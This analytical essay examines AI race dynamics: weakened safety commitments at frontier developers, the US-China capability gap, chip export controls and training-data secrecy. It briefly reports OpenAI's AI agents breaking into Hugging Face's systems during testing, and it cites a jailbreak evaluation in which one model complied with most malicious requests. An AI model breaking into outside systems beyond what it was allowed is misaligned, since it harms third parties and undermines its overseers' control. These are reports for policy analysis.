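OpenAI added a clause of this kind in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the rival's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI itself judges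 whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt comparable ones.

Anthropic's policy changed more dramatically. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a rule for pausing. If a model in training became as capable as one that required stricter security, and Anthropic did not yet have that security in place, it would stop training until it did. (A footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, so the promise was never quite unconditional.)

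In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) puts more weight on experience, explaining that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, call the change the most significant update the policy has had. A more hostile commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation but one that "doesn't seem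 wrong".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

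An appendix describes when rivals' behaviour would bind Anthropic to more caution. Two of its commitments involve delay, and both concern models that could greatly speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
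- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety and delay until it can.

This leaves out the case that critics of racing worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but doesn't promise to. The first commitment resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take full safety precautions without risking defeat only while its lead is large enough.

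These documents show that expected competition has weakened what developers promise, but not that it has changed what they do. Anthropic's policy states that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and the company still plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. There is also some reason to doubt that competition is why the promises were weakened, since a company that wants to drop an expensive or awkward commitment will find it more comfortable to blame its competitors than to admit its own motive.

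### Reports of haste, and a case of slowing down

Most evidence that a developer hurried a particular release because of a rival comes from unnamed employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and people familiar with the process linked this to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter tests fit both accounts, and an outsider couldn't choose between them without knowing what the testers missed.

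A later case is even harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether, in July 2026, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that it had, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. Even if the newspaper is right, reorganisations can have many causes, and the timing alone would not show that a competitor prompted this one.

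OpenAI's behaviour the following month points the other way. The company paused some of its frontier training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's post of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, described stronger monitoring and security that would guide how fast the company developed new models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

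So a developer with close rivals at home can slow down and pay for extra safeguards, at least for a while. But this one did so after a public security failure, when carrying on would also have hurt it. The case is little evidence of what a developer would do when the danger is only predicted.

OpenAI also said in August that it would rewrite its safety framework, and the new version could change or remove the clause on rivals. OpenAI still referred readers to the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability.

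### Safety practice in the two countries

In its policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic presents Chinese developers as less careful than American ones. It reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

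That count covers only what companies published. Some developers may test their models and keep the results private, so the true share that runs tests could be higher. The count is also at least a year old as of late 2026, and AI changes quickly enough that it may be out of date.

The paper's most striking figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The method alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap, but the result covers only one technique and a model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 and has since replaced. It also measures resistance to misuse, which doesn't show whether a model is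 easy or hard to control.

Anthropic cites a newer independent assessment, from April 2026, in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. This suggests that the gap was not limited to DeepSeek.

Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures, and CAISI belongs to a government that is a party to the rivalry. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong. However, the paper gives less attention to what Chinese developers have promised. Z.ai signed the international safety commitments that developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set that December. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia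 AI published a framework with thresholds for severe risks, much like those of American developers. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in China now worry about AI safety, but finds that this concern has not yet led to practices that match American ones.

According to the published evidence, American developers test more openly than Chinese developers, and American models resist misuse better. This does not show that the race explains the difference, because developers in both countries have close rivals at home. Something else must account for much of the gap.

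### Cost, inexperience and different rules

Cost is one possible reason developers skip safeguards. A safeguard that adds 20% to a computing bill is much harder to accept for a developer short of chips, as most Chinese developers are, than for one with plenty. But cost is partly tied to competition, because a company without rivals could pass the expense on to its customers or accept a delay.

How a developer releases its models also affects its incentive to build in safeguards. Anthropic points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. A company that plans to release its models this way therefore gains less from making them refuse dangerous requests, whether or not it is in a hurry.

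Experience probably plays a part too. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, and some revisions that could look like loosening under competitive pressure had other stated reasons. For example, in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Developers that started later have had less time to make and correct such mistakes.

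Developers also face different legal requirements. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices meet emerging requirements in California and the European Union. A company with little business in either place has less reason to produce such a document. The number of documents a developer publishes can therefore reflect its legal duties as much as its concern for safety.

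None of these explanations rules out an effect of competition. To separate their effects from that of competition, researchers would need records that follow the same developer over time and show how long it tested each model, what it found and which rival releases were imminent. Developers hold most of those records and have little incentive to publish them.

### What experts believe

Without such records, researchers have asked experts for their judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 people who work on AI risks in 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

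The experts placed "competitive dynamics" among the most severe of 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. "Catastrophe" here is a broad term that includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

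These figures are opinions, and there are good reasons to think they are on the high side. The study acknowledges that people who study a danger tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. The most worried experts may also have been the most willing to take part, and the experts rated only the risks they knew about. When all the panel's members chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

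More fundamentally, the survey defined the risk as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts judged how much harm that effect would cause, not whether competition reduces safety. The study is also not entirely independent of the experiment with paid players, since Han is one of the many contributors to both. The large drop under precautions is more encouraging for anyone who hopes to slow the race, but Saeri and colleagues caution that it may be partly arithmetic, because a risk that starts higher can fall further.

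## Chips, export controls and the gap between US and Chinese models

How much a developer has to fear from a rival depends partly on how close the rival is. In 2026 the best Chinese models that outsiders could test were roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones. The American advantage in compute is much larger, and since 2022 the US government has tried to protect it with export controls.

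### Estimates of the lead

In early 2024 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, thought Chinese generative AI was at least two years behind, according to Fortune (2024). The gap appears smaller in test results. The research organisation Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

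Government testers reached similar figures in 2026. In April CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. For hacking ability alone, the UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

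Then Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, and some commentators concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that it had collapsed far faster than expected. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. By late November the mood had reversed, and Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months. The warning looks more like a forecast of the effects of new American restrictions than a measurement of any new model.

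### Why the estimates differ

Analysts measure a lead in months by scoring every model, finding when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score, and counting the months between the two releases. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) does this for Kimi K3 using two indexes. Because two models rarely have the same score, it compares K3 with the American models just below and just above it. As a second method, it fits a trend line to each country's releases.

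| Index | Lag behind the nearest American models | Lag between the trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of index matters more than the choice of method. The Artificial Analysis Index combines benchmarks (standard tests) using weights that its makers choose, and 58% of the weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, where K3 is strong. The Epoch index estimates a single capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a high score on an easy test reveals little about a strong model. K3 did worse on hard mathematics, where it still trailed the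 seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

The Epoch index is probably the better guide to general ability, but it isn't precise. scaling01 calculated K3's score from early results, and the 90% confidence interval is 4.3 points wide, which is more than three months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace of 14.3 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If so, K3 was ordinary progress and not the sudden leap it appeared to be.

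Percentages are a poor way to express the gap. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that it had shrunk to 2.7%. That figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so if Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in the models. The 39-point difference means that people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time, but it doesn't show how many months separate the two. Nor does the record low of about 3% in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

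Unreleased models make the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company gave it to selected partners. scaling01 also guesses that American developers' longer safety testing could add another month to the true gap. Chinese developers may be holding models back too, but outsiders don't know how good those models are.

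The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3's average cost per task as $0.94, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about half the $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3 therefore lacked the large cost advantage over its closest rivals that earlier Chinese models had. Anthropic reports that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models. A country could be close behind in capability and much further behind in use, or the reverse if its models were cheap enough.

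### How a shortage of chips holds a developer back

A developer with fewer chips has to train for longer or use less computation. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips could finish that run in about five months. With 10,000 chips it would take four years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

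Chinese developers have mostly trained their models with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which the smaller cluster could perform in 12 days. That is less than 1% of the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI had released four months earlier, yet Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147. A follower can evidently get close to an existing model without matching its training compute.

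The shortage also affects research. Before a large training run, researchers test many ideas on small models, discard most of them and try the rest on bigger models, because an improvement that works at small scale may disappear at large scale. A developer with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas, or test them on larger models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, uses still more compute, since the model has to generate every attempt.

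Developers need the same chips for research and for serving customers. Every answer uses compute, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a chatbot. A developer short of chips must either turn customers away and lose revenue or take chips from its researchers. In November 2026, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

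These differences help explain how Chinese models can be only months behind even though Chinese companies have a fraction of the compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's real advantage was its total stock of chips, which determines how widely it can use AI. It also predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, but on Epoch's index they did not.

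### How many chips each side has

Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much aggregate compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The analysis measures compute in total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The forecast depends on both companies delivering what they plan.

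It is also easy to misread as a comparison of the two countries, though it leaves out some of the chips available to each. Including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would widen the gap, while including other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle would narrow it. Another study that Anthropic cites compares the countries directly and puts US compute at about 11 times that of China's AI sector, provided that Washington tightens its restrictions.

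The gap looks smaller when measured by investment. The research firm Rhodium Group puts China's AI build-out at 15% to 20% of the American level, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). It expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as the year before. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. The Chinese total is 21% of that, but it probably buys a smaller share of the compute because Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best chips.

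The difference between individual developers can be just as large. In one year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

China cannot easily make up the shortfall at home. Its chipmakers have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. They also struggle to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei could therefore be unable to make enough AI chips even if its designs were excellent.

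### How the controls work

A company that wants to export a restricted item must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the controls can apply to a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. BIS says the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

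The first rules covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, which kept the computing power but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In October 2023 BIS stopped considering the speed of data exchange, and chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more now generally need a licence. Some less powerful chips also need one if they pack enough performance into a small area. Nvidia's H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, while its next chip for China, the H20, scored just under 2,400.

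In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and expanded its authority over foreign-made items, as the law firm Covington explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024). BIS changed the rules again after the discovery that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had made processors that ended up in Huawei products. In January 2025 its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out further checks for chip manufacturers and the companies that package and test chips.

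The US government has tightened its export controls on chips, but it has also deliberately created gaps in them by permitting some sales. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then reversed course in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as powerful as the H100 and has more memory, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

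Smuggling is another way around the export controls. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites statements by US officials and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that since 2024 US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought many Nvidia chips.

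Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This did not break the export rules, which covered chip sales but not remote access.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power. According to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), the new rule requires exporters to get licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. It also requires data centres anywhere in the world to get licences to provide large volumes of advanced computing power to companies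 headquartered in China.

*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, described the department as scrambling to look tough after accusations that it had ignored smuggling. The rule will be hard to enforce. Officials can count chips, but a Chinese company that rents computing power through an intermediary may look like any other foreign customer.

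### Whether the controls preserve the lead

Chinese companies' statements are the best evidence that the controls hurt them. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company told interviewers that the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic. Leading Chinese developers say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints, and they blame export controls for it. TheWhiteBox's *US-China War Guide for 2026* reports that the head of development for Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese developers a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

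Executives who want to buy more chips have a reason to exaggerate the shortage. But a company hurts itself when it tells investors that a product will be late, so Tencent's and Alibaba's November statements are harder to dismiss.

The gap between US and Chinese models has not clearly grown as the export controls tightened and their effects accumulated, as it should have if the controls were enough to hold China back. Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the closed frontier in 2026, and the gap in hacking ability also narrowed, according to the British figures. Supporters of the controls reply that smuggling, renting and distillation kept Chinese developers close, and that these developers would have caught up completely with unrestricted access to chips. That may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without controls. The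 rules also began before ChatGPT appeared, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare with.

Rhodium estimates that revenue from Chinese companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote its report, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than chip controls in the long run. If he is right, removing the controls would help Chinese developers less than their executives suggest, because the developers could not afford to build on the American scale.

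Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, especially in serving customers and training very large models. No one knows how many months of the US lead they account for.

### What the controls may cost

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Huawei has gained, because Chinese developers that cannot buy from Nvidia are a captive market for it. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI effort. But Beijing launched its main programmes for chip self-sufficiency years before the controls. It also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 in 2025, after Washington had allowed the sale, so it was willing to give up American chips to protect domestic ones.

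Anthropic treats Huawei's falling share of compute as evidence that China's chipmaking effort is failing. But Huawei's output could be growing even as its share falls, since Nvidia is growing too. Export controls have given Chinese chipmakers more customers but denied them the best tools. So far the lack of tools seems to have mattered more, though that could change over a decade.

Critics also argue that chip scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts describe them as taking a leaner path than American developers, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Kimi K2's modest training run fits that description, but Kimi K3 fits it less well because it is by far the largest open-weight model so far and tends to use a lot of text to reach an answer. Efficiency is also a weak reason to expect China to overtake the US, because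 when Chinese developers publish their methods, American developers can apply them with many more chips.

The damage to relations is easier to see. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing promised to respond as the deadline for a minerals deal approached. Such protests do not show that the controls will prevent an agreement on AI. Reuters notes that Trump often makes threats over technology before meeting Chinese leaders, which suggests that both sides may treat chips partly as something to bargain with.

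The claim that export controls make Beijing hurry has the least support. It is plausible, because a government that sees its rival cutting off supplies may conclude that AI is more important than it had thought. Chinese AI spending doubled in 2026, which is consistent with the claim but equally consistent with ordinary commercial ambition. American companies are spending far more without any such restrictions. Better evidence would have to come from inside the Chinese government.

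### How the size of the lead changes incentives

A developer with a small lead has less room for caution. Three extra months of testing would cut a four-month lead to one month, but would still leave six months of a nine-month lead. How much each month matters also depends on how fast models improve. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer with a five-month lead has models that can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower's can, and a nine-month lead raises that to 4.8 times.

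Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead that long would relieve the pressure from China, but American developers would still have close rivals at home.

A narrow gap makes a sprint look worthwhile to the side that is behind. A wide gap could lead that side to give up on the frontier and concentrate on cheap, widely used models, or make it more interested in an agreement that limits both sides. It could also make theft or sabotage more tempting, particularly if the side that is behind believes the winner will take everything. Alibaba continues to invest heavily even though its head of model development thinks it is unlikely to overtake the Americans, which suggests that the company expects to profit even in second place.

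Chinese developers may well need longer to catch up with American models than the length of the current American lead. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but expected Chinese developers to need between eight and a half and 11 months from April 2026 to match Mythos Preview. If the faster trends hold, Moonshot and Z.ai would match it in the last days of December.

Even those forecasts assume that Chinese progress will continue as before, but an American slowdown could change it. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities that China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other help from American models. If the American contribution is large, Chinese progress would slow when American developers stopped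 releasing better models, and a pause could safely last longer than the American lead suggests. If it is small, Chinese developers would keep advancing at nearly the same speed, and stricter controls on chips and models would give the United States little extra time.

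## Closed training data, hidden models and copying between rivals

Officials can at least try to count chips, but training data and models are much easier to hide and also easier to copy. Developers in both countries keep most of what goes into their models secret, so each side has trouble judging the other. But once customers can use a model, a rival can use its answers to train its own. In 2026, American developers and security agencies accused many of the leading Chinese developers of doing this with American models on a huge scale.

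### What developers disclose about training data

The most thorough comparison is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure about how they build, test and distribute their main models. Twenty of the points concern data. For example, a company can score by naming the five largest sources of each kind of data, or by publishing the instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples.

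Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and training data was among the topics they revealed least about. Part of the fall comes from changes in the method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that the researchers set a higher bar for several of the points and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously released. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the compute behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025.

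| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The companies in the top group sell mainly to businesses and are not at the frontier. American companies scored slightly higher than foreign ones, mostly because they explained more about how people may use their models, which has little to do with data. Even that small difference is uncertain. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. (Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports either.)

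Companies that release open-weight models are secretive too. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues call three of the most influential open developers, scored 30 on average. The other four companies in the middle group, which mostly sell access to closed models, averaged about 40. When DeepSeek released V3, it disclosed that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but not where the text came from. V3's parameters are public, but nobody can extract a list of sources from them.

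### What the law makes developers reveal

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027. Developers use a standard form to name the large public datasets they used, list the websites that supplied the most material, and state whether they trained on users' data or on text from other AI models. The requirement also covers open-weight models, including Chinese ones. But the summary reveals little about how a developer selected and mixed its data, which is probably what its rivals most want to know.

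California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026, as AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* notes. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets, covering the sources or owners, the approximate size, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Developers may be able to comply with a few general paragraphs.

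China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers that offer a service to the public to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. These developers must also explain the source, scale and type of their training data if regulators ask, but they don't have to tell the public. The Chinese government can therefore find out far more about its own developers' data than the US government can about American developers' data.

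### Why developers keep their data secret

Good training data is expensive to assemble, and a developer that described its methods in detail would save its rivals much of the cost. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not explaining how it had built the dataset. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese developers copy American models partly to avoid investing in their own data pipelines.

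Copyright is an equally strong reason. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. A detailed list of sources would give future plaintiffs evidence, so lawyers have good reason to prefer a vague one.

Developers can also cite security, because someone who knew exactly which websites a developer collects text from could plant material there to corrupt the next model. This justifies hiding some details, but it is a weak reason to withhold a general description of the training data.

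Rendall and colleagues argue that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. They are probably right about technical methods and unreleased models. Competition with China is less of a reason for keeping training data closed, because American developers would fear domestic rivals and copyright lawsuits even if there were no Chinese developers.

### How secrecy makes a rival look more dangerous

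Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test by its own ability, but 20 of the 100 questions appeared in its training data with their answers. If it has memorised those 20 and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 68%. Outsiders who can't inspect the data can't tell whether the extra eight points reflect progress or leaked questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Testers can write new questions, but that takes time, and the first scores have usually made headlines by then.

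Closed training data also makes it hard to tell how a rival made its gains. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many investors took it as proof that Chinese researchers could match American models cheaply. According to Just Security, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had not published enough for outsiders to determine how much of its progress came from its own research and how much from OpenAI's models, so they could not tell how fast it would advance if American developers slowed down.

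Unreleased models also make it harder to know what a rival can do. While only Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, most people in China had no way of knowing its abilities. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in response to the model, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had suddenly mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A developer's researchers can also use a hidden model to help build the next one.

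This uncertainty can speed up both sides even if neither is paranoid. If the best public American model is seven months ahead of the best public Chinese one, a cautious American official might allow for an unreleased Chinese model that is three months ahead of the public one, and plan for a lead of four months. A cautious Chinese official might allow for an unreleased American model that is four months ahead of the public one, and plan for a gap of 11 months. The American official would conclude that the lead is about to disappear, the Chinese official would conclude that China is falling badly behind, and both would have a reason to hurry.

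Something similar happened with the first atomic bomb. Uncertainty about Germany's progress was one of the main reasons the Manhattan Project moved so fast, but Germany turned out to be far behind.

### Whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer

It would seem to follow that openness makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, described earlier, teams trade safety for speed, and "enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

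| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1, capabilities spread twice as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the safest case is the one where teams don't know where they stand in the race. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so it has less reason to make one. But a team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead.

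Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance by arguing that researchers did not know how hard it would be to build AI. That was reasonable in 2013. Frontier developers now test their own models constantly, so the two lower rows matter more, and their results are mixed. When enmity is 0.5, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Countries compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues,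 the slightest lead guarantees victory. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the result less certain, public knowledge of capabilities became safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races.

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys them. Suppose two firms have been keeping to the safety threshold and one secretly speeds up. By the time its rival finds out, the faster firm has built a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the safe pace. The rival can then race too, but it can't easily remove that lead, so a firm gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

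The table applies their formula to the earlier example, in which the threshold moves at half of full speed, with a constant hazard above the threshold. Only the relative sizes of the lags matter, because the model's unit of time does not correspond to a number of months.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
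| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

When the danger is moderate, even a short period of secrecy can end restraint. When it is great enough, firms hold back however long the secrecy lasts, because a firm that cheats is likely to destroy its own profits. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten this period by letting outside evaluators track their internal models. Their analysis assumes that an AI system causes no danger until its developer deploys it, which makes hidden models look safer than they are. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

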